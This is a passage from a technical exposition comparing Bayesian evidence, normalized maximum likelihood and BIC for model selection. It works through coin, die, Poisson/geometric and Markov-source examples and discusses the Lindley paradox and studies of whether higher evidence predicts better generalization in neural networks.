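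MacKay mentions Edwin Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has an evidence of 1. Its prior probability must be tiny, because there is a similar hypothesis for every other data set. Description length makes the effect of this prior easier to see, because the data take no bits to encode once the hypothesis is specified, but specifying it takes about as many bits as sending the data directly.

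Grünwald and Roos answer that the evidence is only one way to turn a model into a single distribution over data sets. The usual argument for the Bayesian Occam's razor is that probabilities must add up to one, so a model that fits many data sets well cannot give a high probability to each. They point out that this holds for any distribution, including NML, which also has a worst-case guarantee that does not depend on the model being true. The three-outcome example showed an NML distribution that no prior on the model can reproduce, so the two approaches are not equivalent. In a blog post, *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, Grünwald adds that theorems by Barron guarantee that MDL inference is consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as data accumulate, whereas Bayesian inference is known to be inconsistent in some cases. He also concedes that practical MDL methods have a subjective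 component, often similar to a prior.

MacKay's criticism is fair for two-part codes, which take extra effort to approximate the evidence and do so with a slight loss. It does not cover NML, which Rissanen adopted only in 1996 and the 2003 chapter does not discuss. For a regular model, the evidence and NML differ only in the constant term, and with the Jeffreys prior even that difference disappears in large samples. The difference matters most when nobody has a prior they believe in, because the width of the prior then determines much of the Occam factor.

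### The choice of scale

The Laplace approximation to the evidence depends on whether we describe a coin by its bias or by its log odds, although the evidence itself is the same either way if we convert the prior correctly. A posterior density that looks Gaussian on one scale is skewed on the other, and its peak moves. After seven heads in ten tosses with a uniform prior on the bias, the density peaks at a bias of 0.70, but on the log-odds scale it peaks at the value corresponding to a bias of 0.67.

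An exercise from MacKay's chapter shows how much this can matter. In thirty rolls of a die, the six faces come up 3, 3, 2, 2, 9 and 11 times. In one model the die is fair, and in the other the face probabilities have a uniform prior.

| Calculation | Code length (nats) | Odds against a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 53.75 | – |
| Unknown probabilities, exact | 52.07 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Laplace approximation in the probabilities | 51.75 | 7.4 to 1 |
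| Laplace approximation in the log ratios of the probabilities | 52.18 | 4.8 to 1 |

The approximation's error is about a third as large on the logarithmic scale. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so the posterior for a rarely seen face is lopsided, and taking logarithms makes it more symmetrical. MacKay discusses this exercise and the choice of scale in a 1998 note. With ten heads in ten tosses, the peak on the bias scale is at the edge of the range, so a Gaussian centred there makes no sense. On the log-odds scale the approximation still works, giving a code length of 2.48 nats, compared with the exact 2.40.

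For a regular model with its best fit in the interior, the difference between scales shrinks like 1/n. The exact evidence depends on scale in a different way, and more data do not remove that dependence. A prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another, so Balasubramanian objects that using a uniform prior by default makes the evidence for a model depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. For a coin, a prior uniform in the arcsine of the square root of the bias is the Jeffreys prior, and its code lengths differ from those of a prior uniform in the bias even in large samples.

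## When is the asymptotic formula accurate enough to choose a model?

The large-sample formulas for the code length have a leading term, (d/2) ln n, and a constant. Many statisticians use only the leading term to choose between models, because they can compute it without a prior or an integral. Adding the constant improves the choice in some problems and makes it much worse in others, even when every model is regular.

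### The Bayesian information criterion

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proposed choosing the model with the smallest value of

−ln p(x|θ̂) + (d/2) ln n.

This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Many authors double it, which changes no ranking. It comes from the Laplace approximation, which in large samples gives the evidence a code length of

−ln p(x|θ̂) + (d/2) ln n + [ln(1/w(θ̂)) + ½ ln det I(θ̂) − (d/2) ln 2π].

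The terms in brackets do not grow with n, so Schwarz dropped them. He proved that the resulting error stays bounded as n grows, for exponential families in which each model is a flat slice of a larger parameter space. The prior density may have any shape, as long as it is bounded above and away from zero. But the error need not be small, and BIC can misstate the odds between two models by a fixed factor, however large the sample.

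The terms in brackets contain everything that distinguishes two models with the same number of parameters. They sum to zero when the prior density at the best fit is √det I(θ̂)/(2π)^(d/2). This is the peak density of a Gaussian prior that carries as much information as one observation, so BIC behaves like the evidence under such a prior, centred on the best fit.

Restoring only part of the constant can make the approximation worse. Lanterman recounts that David Draper proposed keeping the term −(d/2) ln 2π, and that other statisticians replied with examples in which Schwarz's version (BIC) was more accurate. For 61 heads in 100 tosses with a uniform prior, the exact penalty for an unknown bias is 2.11 nats, while BIC gives 2.30 and Draper's version gives 1.38.

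BIC is still widely used. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses it as an approximate evidence score in a system that searches for mechanistic models with the help of a language model. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) advises against it for studies of exoplanet atmospheres, where the posterior is often far from Gaussian and the maximum likelihood alone is a poor summary of it.

### A coin on the borderline

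After 61 heads in 100 tosses, a bias of 0.61 fits better than a fair coin by 2.44 nats. Whether that justifies a free parameter depends on the formula:

| Criterion | Penalty for unknown bias (nats) | Preferred model | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 2.30 | Unknown bias | 0.14 |
| Laplace approximation, uniform prior | 2.10 | Unknown bias | 0.34 |
| Exact evidence, uniform prior | 2.11 | Unknown bias | 0.33 |
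| Rissanen's expansion of NML | 2.53 | Fair coin | 0.09 |
| Exact NML | 2.58 | Fair coin | 0.14 |

Both expansions that include a constant are accurate here, with errors of 0.01 and 0.05 nats. The evidence and NML give different results because the uniform prior favours biases near the middle of the range, while NML minimises the worst-case regret, so more accurate calculation cannot remove the difference.

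No margin in the table exceeds odds of 1.4 to 1, so none of the criteria strongly supports either model. With 60 heads the gain in fit falls to 2.01 nats and all five criteria select the fair coin, while with 62 it rises to 2.91 nats and all five select an unknown bias. The criteria therefore disagree only at 61 or 39 heads. A fair coin gives one of these counts 1.4% of the time, so the choice of formula rarely matters for a single well-determined parameter.

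### The width of the prior

A wide enough prior can make the constant as large as we like. Suppose n observations have Gaussian noise of variance 1. One model sets the mean to zero, and the other gives it a flat prior over an interval of width W. If the sample mean is z standard errors from zero, fitting the mean improves the fit by z²/2 nats, and the penalty is about ln(W√n/√(2π)).

With n = 100 and a sample mean of 0.4, z is 4 and the gain is 8 nats:

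| Width of the prior | Penalty (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 75 to 1 for a free mean |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.3 to 1 for zero |
| 1,000,000 | 15.2 | 1,300 to 1 for zero |

The data are the same in each row. Maurice Bartlett pointed out this effect in a 1957 comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) explains that with an infinitely wide prior, the simpler model wins whatever the fit. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that this is paradoxical only to someone who thinks a very wide prior expresses ignorance. In this example, a prior with a width of a million puts almost all its probability on means thousands of standard deviations from zero, and a sample mean of 0.4 is strong evidence against that.

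Lindley's paradox concerns sample size. Suppose W is 10 and the estimate is always three standard errors from zero, which a conventional significance test would count as strong evidence against zero. The gain in fit is 4.5 nats for every n, but the penalty rises from 3.7 nats at n = 100 to 6.0 at n = 10,000, so the evidence favours a free mean in the smaller sample and a mean of zero in the larger one. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) therefore treats the width of the prior and the measurement error as separate quantities.

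BIC has no explicit prior, but in this model its penalty of ½ ln n equals that of a flat prior with a width of √(2π) ≈ 2.5 noise standard deviations, so it implicitly assumes that the mean lies in a range of about that width. A wide prior on a parameter that both models share does much less harm, because its density enters both code lengths and nearly cancels.

### When the Fisher integral is infinite

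NML has no prior, but it has the same problem with unbounded parameters. The Fisher information for a Gaussian mean is constant, so the integral of its square root over the whole real line is infinite. The exact normalising integral also diverges, so no NML code exists. Grünwald and Roos note that this happens with almost every parametric model whose outcomes are unbounded.

De Rooij and Grünwald (2006), in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, compared ways of handling infinite complexity using two models for counts. The Poisson model describes the number of independent events in a fixed period, and the geometric model describes the number of failures before the first success. Both can be described by a single parameter, the mean μ. The Fisher information is 1/μ for the Poisson model and 1/(μ(μ+1)) for the geometric model. The asymptotic formula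 uses the integral of its square root, which is infinite for both models.

| Repair | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the integral, as BIC does | Models with equal numbers of parameters are equally flexible | Strong bias towards Poisson |
| Limit the mean to a fixed range | The range is known in advance | Good or very bad, depending on the limit |
| Send a range first, then use Rissanen's expansion within it | A reasonable code for the ranges | Reasonable |
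| Treat the limit as another parameter and normalise again | The sum becomes finite after a few rounds | Still infinite after one round |
| Forecast each count from the best fit to earlier ones | The data vary as much as the model predicts | Growing bias towards geometric |
| Use the Jeffreys prior and score only the counts after the first | The first count need not affect the choice | Most dependable |

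Dropping the integral amounts to choosing whichever model fits better. At a mean of 4, this rule misclassified geometric data as Poisson about four times as often as it misclassified Poisson data as geometric, and at a mean of 16 about twenty times as often. Setting an upper limit on the mean corrects the bias by adding a penalty for the Poisson model, which is 0.53 nats with a limit of 10, 1.20 with a limit of 100 and 2.03 with a limit of 1,000. Choosing the limit can therefore produce any desired correction, and the theory does not determine which limit to use.

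Forecasting's poor result surprised de Rooij and Grünwald, because its code length has the standard leading term when the model is true. They later proved that in general the term is ½ ln n times the ratio of the data's variance to the variance of the model's best-fitting distribution. At a mean of 4, geometric counts have a variance of 20 and Poisson counts a variance of 4. The Poisson model's penalty on geometric data is therefore five times the usual one, and the geometric model's penalty on Poisson data is a fifth of the usual one, so both effects favour the geometric model.

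The last repair works because a single count turns the Jeffreys prior, which here has infinite total weight, into a proper distribution for μ. De Rooij and Grünwald also tested whether each criterion's probabilities for the two models match actual frequencies. With eight counts and a mean of 8, this repair was fairly well calibrated. When simple maximum likelihood gave the Poisson model a probability of about 0.5, only about 20% of the data sets were Poisson.

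A more general fix multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" v(θ) before maximising and normalising. The code then allows more regret for parameter values where v is small. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) shows that limiting the range and conditioning on early data are special cases of this method, and acknowledges that the choice of v is subjective. Choosing v is therefore much like choosing a prior.

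### Where the constant helps

The constant is most useful for comparing models with the same number of parameters, because BIC penalizes them equally. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared two economic theories of risky choice, each with two parameters. In expected utility theory, both parameters control the curvature of the utility function, so their effects overlap. In dual theory, one parameter controls the curvature of a function that distorts probabilities and the other controls its height, so the theory can fit many more patterns of choice. The parametric complexity is 1.88 nats for expected utility theory and 5.12 nats for dual theory.

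Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from expected utility theory and 10,000 from dual theory, each with noisy valuations of 50 lotteries. When expected utility was true, BIC chose it in 48% of the data sets, cross-validation in 68%, and description length with the complexity term in 99%. Dual theory often fitted the noise slightly better, but its advantage exceeded the 3.24-nat difference in complexity in only about 1% of these data sets. When dual theory was true, every method chose it about 99% of the time.

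Penalties based on parameter counts can also mislead when the counts differ. *Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Non-nested Model Selection* (2026) compared a one-parameter exponential distribution with a two-parameter log-normal distribution on samples of 50. BIC chose wrongly in 3.6% of simulations when the exponential was true and in 19.5% when the log-normal was true. Choosing the better fit without a penalty gave error rates of 14.1% and 4.0%, which are lower on average.

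In time series, Giurcăneanu and Rissanen (2006), in *Estimation of AR and ARMA models by stochastic complexity*, tested Rissanen's expansion on autoregressive models, which predict each value from a weighted sum of the previous ones. The order is the number of previous values. They estimated the Fisher integral by random sampling and found that it grows with the order, from π at order 1 to about 138 at order 3 and 36,000 at order 6. The constant therefore adds to the penalty for higher orders. They simulated a million series for each true order and let each criterion choose an order from one to six. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with Rissanen's expansion first and BIC second:

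| True order | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / 93 | 99 / 95 | 100 / 98 |
| 2 | 72 / 79 | 85 / 85 | 88 / 87 |
| 3 | 49 / 52 | 74 / 71 | 84 / 79 |

At n = 50 and above, the constant helps or makes no difference. At n = 25 it makes the criterion worse at orders 2 and 3, which Giurcăneanu and Rissanen attribute to an inaccurate approximation of the Fisher information. The estimates of the integrals for orders 5 and 6 are rough, since they changed by a factor of about two when the number of sampling points rose tenfold.

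### Where the constant reverses the penalty

If one model is a special case of another, its exact parametric complexity cannot be higher. Rissanen's expansion can violate this rule in small samples. Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, calculated when that happens. Let V₁ be the Fisher integral of the smaller model and V₂ that of the larger one, which has k more parameters. The two penalties are equal at

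n′ = 2π (V₁/V₂)^(2/k).

Below n′, the smaller model has the larger penalty. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the expansion selects the larger model whatever the data are.

Heck and colleagues found this in models that psychologists use. For a five-parameter and a four-parameter model of how people remember the source of information, n′ is at least 292, but a published data set has only 240 observations per group. For a pair of models of how people remember who said what in a conversation, n′ is at least 2,568, but three published experiments have only 1,920 observations each. As in the coin model with a second, barely determined parameter, the Fisher integral undercounts the distributions in the larger model.

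With thousands of parameters the errors become enormous. Roos and Zou, in *Keep it Simple Stupid*, studied Markov sources of orders 0 to 10 at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. In a source of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols, which form its context. For an alphabet of four symbols and n = 10,000, the penalties in bits are:

| Order | Parameters | Constant ln V, in bits | Rissanen's expansion | NML by simulation | BIC |
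|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | −45 | 211 | 212 | 319 |
| 5 | 3,072 | −12,420 | 3,917 | 4,870 | 20,410 |
| 6 | 12,288 | −62,050 | 3,299 | 10,370 | 81,640 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | −28,490,000 | −11,760,000 | 19,950 | 20,900,000 |

The expansion is almost exact at order 2. Order 6 gets a smaller penalty than order 5, even though order 5 is a special case of order 6. At order 10 the penalty is negative, and its magnitude is far greater than the 20,000 bits needed to send the raw data, so the expansion always selects order 10.

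We can see where the huge constant comes from by treating each context as a separate four-sided die. An order-10 model has about a million contexts, so each die is rolled only n/4¹⁰ times on average. The leading term uses the whole sample size n for every parameter, so the constant subtracts about 31 million bits to correct for this. At n = 10,000, most contexts never occur and learning their probabilities takes no bits, but the expansion assigns each context about −11 bits.

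BIC errs in the opposite direction, tending to choose orders that are too low. At n = 10,000, its penalty for order 5 is already more than the length of the raw data, so it can never select that order. Roos and Zou tested selection on simulated sequences of 10 to 1,000,000 symbols. With a two-symbol alphabet and at least 10,000 observations, the expansion nearly always chose the right order. In the other cases it failed, and BIC was generally better even so. A sequential version of NML, which does not rely on the expansion, did better than BIC except at orders 1 and 2.

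Zou and Roos, in *On Model Selection, Bayesian Networks, and the Fisher Information Integral*, found the same pattern in Bayesian networks, where each variable's distribution depends on a few others, called its parents. They used networks of 20 and 40 variables with up to eight parents per variable, and drew 100 data sets at each sample size from 10 to 1,000,000. For 20 four-valued variables with eight parents, the constant was −21 million bits. The expansion needed about 10,000 observations to work well with two-valued variables and about a million with four-valued ones. BIC chose better than the expansion except when the most complex network was the true one. The expansion was right in that case only because it always chose that network. A factorised form of NML, which normalises separately for each part of the network, did almost as well as the evidence under the prior that had generated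 the parameters.

As a rule of thumb, Zou and Roos suggest having more observations than parameters in every model. This was not enough in the psychological examples, where the asymptotic formula put the penalties in the wrong order with five parameters and hundreds of observations. Each parameter needs enough observations that bear on it, so it is safer to check whether the penalties rise from smaller to larger models and, where possible, to compute the evidence or NML without the asymptotic formula.

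### What consistency guarantees

Barron and colleagues show that if one of a countable list of models generated the data, the probability that each of these criteria selects it tends to one as the sample grows. Their first argument compares the evidence under the true model with a mixture of the evidence under all the others. In typical cases the two are mutually singular, meaning that each gives probability one to a set of infinite sequences to which the other gives probability zero. For example, the frequency of heads tends to one half with probability one for a fair coin, but with probability zero under a uniform prior on the bias. The log ratio of the true model's evidence to the mixture then grows without limit. Since the mixture is at least as large as each of its weighted members, the true model scores better than every other model from some sample size on.

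This argument covers almost every parameter value under the prior. The second argument covers every value in many nested families, if we take the true model to be the smallest one that contains the true distribution. A model that leaves out a needed parameter loses an amount of fit proportional to n, which eventually exceeds any penalty that grows like ln n. A model with an unneeded parameter gains about half a nat of fit on average, while its penalty rises by ½ ln n. The constant doesn't affect this result, so BIC is consistent too. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) relies on a 1988 theorem by Haughton that establishes this. The criterion that Hirotugu Akaike proposed before Schwarz has a penalty of one nat per parameter for any n, so even with a lot of data we would still choose the biased-coin model for a fair coin about 16% of the time.

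We can't tell from consistency alone how much data is enough. When a coin is fair, BIC wrongly selects the biased-coin model in 3.5% of samples of 100 tosses and 0.2% of samples of 10,000. But if the probability of heads is 0.51, BIC selects the biased-coin model only about 15% of the time with 10,000 tosses, and it takes about 25,000 tosses to raise that to half the time. For any fixed n, if the probability of heads is close enough to one half without equalling it, BIC almost always wrongly selects the fair-coin model.

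The code used to name the model also matters in finite samples, although Barron and colleagues show that any valid code preserves consistency. Suppose there are 20 candidate predictors, and the sender first states how many the model uses, then which ones. Naming a model with one predictor takes ln 20 = 3.0 nats more than naming the model with none. At n = 400, the ½ ln n penalty for the first predictor is also 3.0 nats, so including the code for the model doubles the penalty.

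## Does a model with higher evidence predict better?

Consistency theorems concern which model generated the data, but people who train models usually want to know how well a trained model will predict new data. By the chain rule, the log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each observation given the earlier ones. This sum includes the first few predictions, which depend mostly on the prior, whereas test error measures only predictions made after training. MacKay's 2003 chapter similarly compares the evidence with leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect averages only the last term of the sum over different orderings of the data.

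### A model that starts badly

Suppose a coin gives exactly seven heads in every block of ten tosses. One model says the coin is fair. Another gives the bias a uniform prior. A third gives it an extreme prior, with density proportional to (θ(1−θ))^(−0.99), which puts about 95% of its weight within 0.01 of 0 or 1. After t tosses with h heads, the extreme prior leads to a forecast of (h+0.01)/(t+0.02) for heads. The code lengths in nats are:

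| Tosses | Fair coin | Uniform prior | Extreme prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 10.84 |
| 11–20 | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.47 |
| 21–30 | 6.93 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| 31–40 | 6.93 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 41–50 | 6.93 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| All 50 | 34.66 | 32.37 | 36.11 |

Most of the damage from the extreme prior comes from a single toss. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the extreme prior gives that tails a probability of 1/102, so encoding it takes 4.6 nats. After that, the prior hardly affects the forecasts. For toss 51, the three models give heads probabilities of 0.500, 0.692 and 0.700. The last forecast comes from the extreme prior, and it is the best of the three if the true bias is 0.7. The extreme prior still has the lowest evidence at that point, with the fair coin favored over it by 4.3 to 1, and its evidence does not overtake the fair coin's until about toss 70.

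The evidence here correctly measures how well each model predicted all fifty tosses, including the early ones. Someone who had bet on every toss using the extreme prior would have less money at the end than someone who had bet as if the coin were fair. But a person who has already seen the fifty tosses and wants to predict the next one should not choose the fair-coin model.

### MacKay's robot arm

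MacKay compared the evidence with test error in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), the companion to his interpolation paper. He trained small neural networks to predict the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its two joints. He used 200 training pairs and obtained about 100 solutions by varying the number of hidden units and the random starting weights. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units.

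MacKay first gave all the weights in a network the same Gaussian prior, and the evidence agreed poorly with test error. He took this as a sign that the prior was wrong. Measuring the inputs in units ten times smaller makes their values ten times larger, so the weights that multiply them must become ten times smaller, while the output weights stay the same. A prior with the same variance for every weight therefore makes sense only if the units happen to suit it. MacKay divided the weights into three classes (those from the inputs to the hidden units, the biases of the hidden units, and the weights and biases of the outputs) and estimated a separate variance for each from the data. The evidence rose, and it agreed much better with test error.

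MacKay did not expect evidence and test error to agree perfectly, and gave several reasons. Test error on a finite test set is noisy. Two models can also fit the same curve and so have equal test error, but the one that was more flexible before fitting has a smaller Occam factor and therefore lower evidence. The evidence also depends on all the parameter values around the best fit, while he measured test error using the best fit alone.

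The experiment supports the evidence less strongly than it may seem to, because MacKay introduced the three classes after seeing that evidence and test error agreed poorly. He recommended looking for a better model when the two disagree. The test set then helps to choose the prior, so good agreement afterwards is not an independent check on the evidence.

### The critique by Lotfi and colleagues

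Thirty years later, researchers had begun using Laplace approximations to the evidence to choose among much larger networks. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues argue that the evidence is a good way to compare hypotheses fixed in advance but an unreliable guide to which trained model will predict best.

One of their examples has the same structure as the coin with the extreme prior, but its prior is less obviously bad. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with frequencies 1 to 9, whose coefficients shrink like 1/d² at frequency d. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three, giving every coefficient in both models a standard normal prior. The larger model contains the true curve and fits it much better, but its log evidence is 28.9, compared with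 53.8 for the smaller model. On average over orderings of the data, the larger model forecasts better from about the fiftieth observation, but the smaller model has higher evidence until there are 297 observations.

The prior causes this, because at frequency 9 its standard deviation is 81 times that of the distribution that generated the coefficients. Once the data determine a coefficient at that frequency, the excess width alone adds ln 81 = 4.4 nats to the code length. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that shrinks like 1/d², it had high evidence and forecast well at all sample sizes.

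Lotfi and colleagues also trained 25 image classifiers of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. When the prior on the weights was narrow, with a precision of 100, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. At precisions of 0.1 and 0.001 the correlation was negative, although the networks' accuracy had hardly changed. Fitting a separate precision for each layer to the data made the correlation positive again, much as MacKay's weight classes had. Fitting one precision for the whole network did not when they compared only the plain convolutional networks. They object that the theory gives no rule for how many such precisions to fit.

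In these networks, part of the mismatch between evidence and prediction may come from the approximation rather than the evidence itself. Suppose an observation is Gaussian with mean sin w and the prior for w is uniform from −π to π. Widening the range to ±10π leaves the distribution of sin w unchanged, so the evidence is the same. But a Laplace approximation covers only one peak of the posterior and misses those added by the wider range, so its estimate of the code length rises by ln 10 = 2.3 nats. A network's posterior also has many peaks, and a wide prior on its weights leads to the same kind of error. Lotfi and colleagues reply that their results with exact evidence, such as the sine waves, show the same pattern. This strongly supports the claim that a model with higher evidence can predict worse, but it doesn't show how much of the negative correlation in the image classifiers would remain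 if the evidence were calculated exactly.

High evidence can also result from overfitting, if the search covers enough priors. Lotfi and colleagues took a standard method for fitting smooth curves, used a small neural network as the prior mean of the curve, and chose the network's weights to maximise the evidence. After training on the first 50 of 100 points, the method gave confident and badly wrong predictions for the rest. In terms of code length, the sender chose the prior after seeing the data, but the code length left out the bits needed to transmit that choice.

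### Conditional evidence

If the early forecasts cause the trouble, we can leave them out. Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional evidence, which is the probability of the later observations given the first m−1:

ln M(x_m, …, x_n | x₁, …, x_{m−1}) = Σ ln M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = m to n.

In effect, the early data improve the prior, and the remaining data test it. If we leave the first ten tosses of the coin example out of the sum, the code lengths are 27.73 nats for the fair coin, 25.19 for the uniform prior and 25.26 for the extreme prior, so both flexible models now beat the fair coin by about 2.5 nats. The result can depend on the order of the data, so Lotfi and colleagues average over random orderings when they can. For the sine waves, the conditional evidence is higher for the model with nine frequencies when the sum starts near the 85th of the 100 points.

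For the image classifiers, the conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy for both wide and narrow priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate but overconfident, and a few confident mistakes sharply lower the probability of the data. Correcting the overconfidence improved the agreement. In a separate test, Lotfi and colleagues trained six well-known network designs on between 250 and 45,000 images. The estimated evidence correlated positively with the test log likelihood for small training sets and negatively for large ones, while the conditional evidence always correlated positively.

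The conditional evidence is close to ordinary validation, so its success is not surprising. To compute it for the Laplace-based networks, Lotfi and colleagues fitted each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the spread of the posterior and scored the predictions on the remaining 15%. They report that the validation loss of the averaged predictions agrees with test accuracy about as well. The conditional evidence differs more from ordinary validation when there are thousands of prior settings to tune, because one can follow its gradient. They used it to tune the neural network inside a curve-fitting method. When training data were scarce, this gave lower test error than tuning with the full evidence, but the gap closed as the data increased.

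Kirsch (2023) points out in *Bayesian Model Selection* that conditional evidence can fail in the same way as the full evidence. A model can forecast badly because its prior conflicts with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or because no parameter value comes close to the truth, which more data cannot fix. If the model with the better prior is further from the truth, it can lead for a long time, and conditional evidence that starts at observation m may still consist mostly of forecasts from that period. With enough data, the evidence per observation, the conditional evidence and the test loss all identify the model closest to the truth, but Kirsch warns that even a large sample may not be enough.

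### What high evidence guarantees

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence on other grounds. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the test loss of parameters drawn at random from a distribution such as the posterior, and some of these bounds improve as the evidence rises. The connection comes from an exact identity:

−ln M(x) = E[−ln p(x|θ)] + D(posterior‖prior),

where E averages over the posterior. For seven heads in ten tosses with a uniform prior, the 7.19 nats are made up of 6.55 for the average fit and 0.64 for the distance between posterior and prior. PAC-Bayes bounds add up the same two ingredients in a slightly different way.

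Pascal Germain and colleagues derived a bound in 2016 that depends on the data only through the evidence. If every observation has a log loss between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1−δ the expected test loss of a random draw from the posterior is at most

b/(1−e^(−b)) × [1 − (δM(x))^(1/n)].

With b = 4, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a code length of 0.3 nats per observation, for example, the bound is 1.07 nats, more than three times the code length. Raising the evidence lowers the bound, but a model with a lower bound need not have the lower loss. The guarantee also requires a prior fixed before anyone sees the data. Comparing k priors has the same effect on an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound as adding ln k nats to the distance between posterior and prior, and searching a continuous range of priors, as in the failed curve fit, removes the guarantee. The bound is therefore a reason to trust a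 fixed model with very high evidence, but it does little to show which of two models with moderate evidence will predict better. The debate is "far from concluded", according to the primer.

A more recent test on neural networks gives more favourable results for the evidence. *Position* (2025) compares measures used to predict test error from a trained network, such as the size of its weights, with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the evidence. The bound uses the probability that a very wide network with random weights would give the correct training labels, so it depends on the functions a network can compute, not on the number of parameters. When the experimenters corrupted some of the labels, test error changed, but several of the measures taken from trained networks levelled off or ranked the networks incorrectly. When training continued long after the networks had fitted the data, several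 measures based on weight size kept growing although test error stayed roughly the same, while the evidence-based bound remained stable. The bound is therefore more dependable than those measures under such changes, but this does not show that it ranks network designs correctly.

### When no parameter value is true

The flexible models considered so far have mostly contained the true distribution P. In practice P usually lies outside the model, and learning can at best find the parameter θ* whose distribution has the smallest relative entropy from P.

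The regret of the evidence depends only on the data and the model. The Laplace approximation therefore still gives the usual regret formula, with the observed curvature in place of the Fisher information, whenever the best fit lies well inside the parameter space and the likelihood has a single sharp peak. The leading term, (d/2) ln n, is the same whether or not the model is true. Two constants change. The observed curvature need not approach the Fisher information, and the log-likelihood at the best fit no longer exceeds that at θ* by d/2 nats on average, so the gap between regret and redundancy is different.

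A code that forecasts each observation from the best fit to the earlier ones is less robust. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, prove that for one-parameter exponential families the leading term of its redundancy is ½ ln n times the ratio of the data's variance to the variance under the model at θ*. This ratio caused the bias towards geometric models in the previous section. It can also lower the redundancy. If every count is 4, the data's variance is zero, and a Poisson forecaster has the right mean from the second observation on, so its redundancy stops growing. For a coin the ratio is always 1, because every distribution over heads and tails is in the model.

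A Gaussian example shows why averaging over parameters helps. The model has an unknown mean and variance 1, but the data have variance 4. After t observations their average has a mean squared error of 4/t, so using it to forecast adds 2/t nats to the expected loss. The evidence with a flat prior uses the same centre but a wider Gaussian, with variance 1 + 1/t. Its expected excess loss is

½ ln(1 + 1/t) + 4(1 + 1/t)/(2(1 + 1/t)) − 2 = ½ ln(1 + 1/t).

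The true variance cancels out of these losses. Leaving out the first observation, for which a flat prior gives no proper predictive distribution, they add up to exactly ½ ln n, or 3.5 nats at n = 1,000. The forecaster who uses the average alone loses a total of 15.0 nats.

The wider Gaussian is outside the model, whose members all have variance 1, and this is essential. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) follows up this result by repairing the forecaster with a small step outside the model. In the Gaussian example, it multiplies the fitted density by (t + ½(x−x̄)²)/(t + ½), where x̄ is the average of the observations so far. This raises the probability of observations far from x̄ just enough to bring the expected loss back to about 1/(2t), whatever the true variance.

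With several parameters, a matrix trace takes the place of the variance ratio. *MLE convergence speed to information projection of exponential family* (Sheena, 2021) shows that the expected relative entropy from the best distribution to the fitted one is approximately a trace divided by 2n. The trace compares the variance of the log likelihood's slopes under P with the log likelihood's curvature, and it equals the number of parameters if the model is true. A similar trace replaces the parameter count in Takeuchi's information criterion, which extends Akaike's criterion to false models.

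*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tests an estimate of that trace that takes little compute, using four small neural network designs trained on a reduced set of handwritten digits. The rank correlations between the estimate and the gap between training and test performance were −0.46, −0.63, −0.19 and 0.28. The correlation was stronger for networks with many parameters per data point. Because its sign changes between designs, the estimate cannot be used to choose between them, so correcting the parameter count for a false model does not by itself solve the problem for networks.

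### A regression that gets worse with more data

For a fixed, finite list of regular models, a false model does limited harm to selection by evidence. The advantage in fit of the model closest to P grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds any difference in the (d/2) ln n terms. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed how badly selection can perform before that point, or with an infinite list, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017).

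In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest example, the true curve is the flat line y = 0, and the models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with Gaussian noise of the same unknown variance everywhere. Each data point has a probability of one half of being exactly (0, 0). Otherwise, x is random and y is pure noise. Every model contains the true curve, and the only false assumption is that the noise is equal everywhere. With 100 points, the Bayesian average over all the polynomials oscillates and predicts badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen remove the points at the origin, it predicts well, even though those points lie exactly on the true curve. When they let the number of available models grow without limit, the posterior moves to worse models of ever higher degree as data accumulate.

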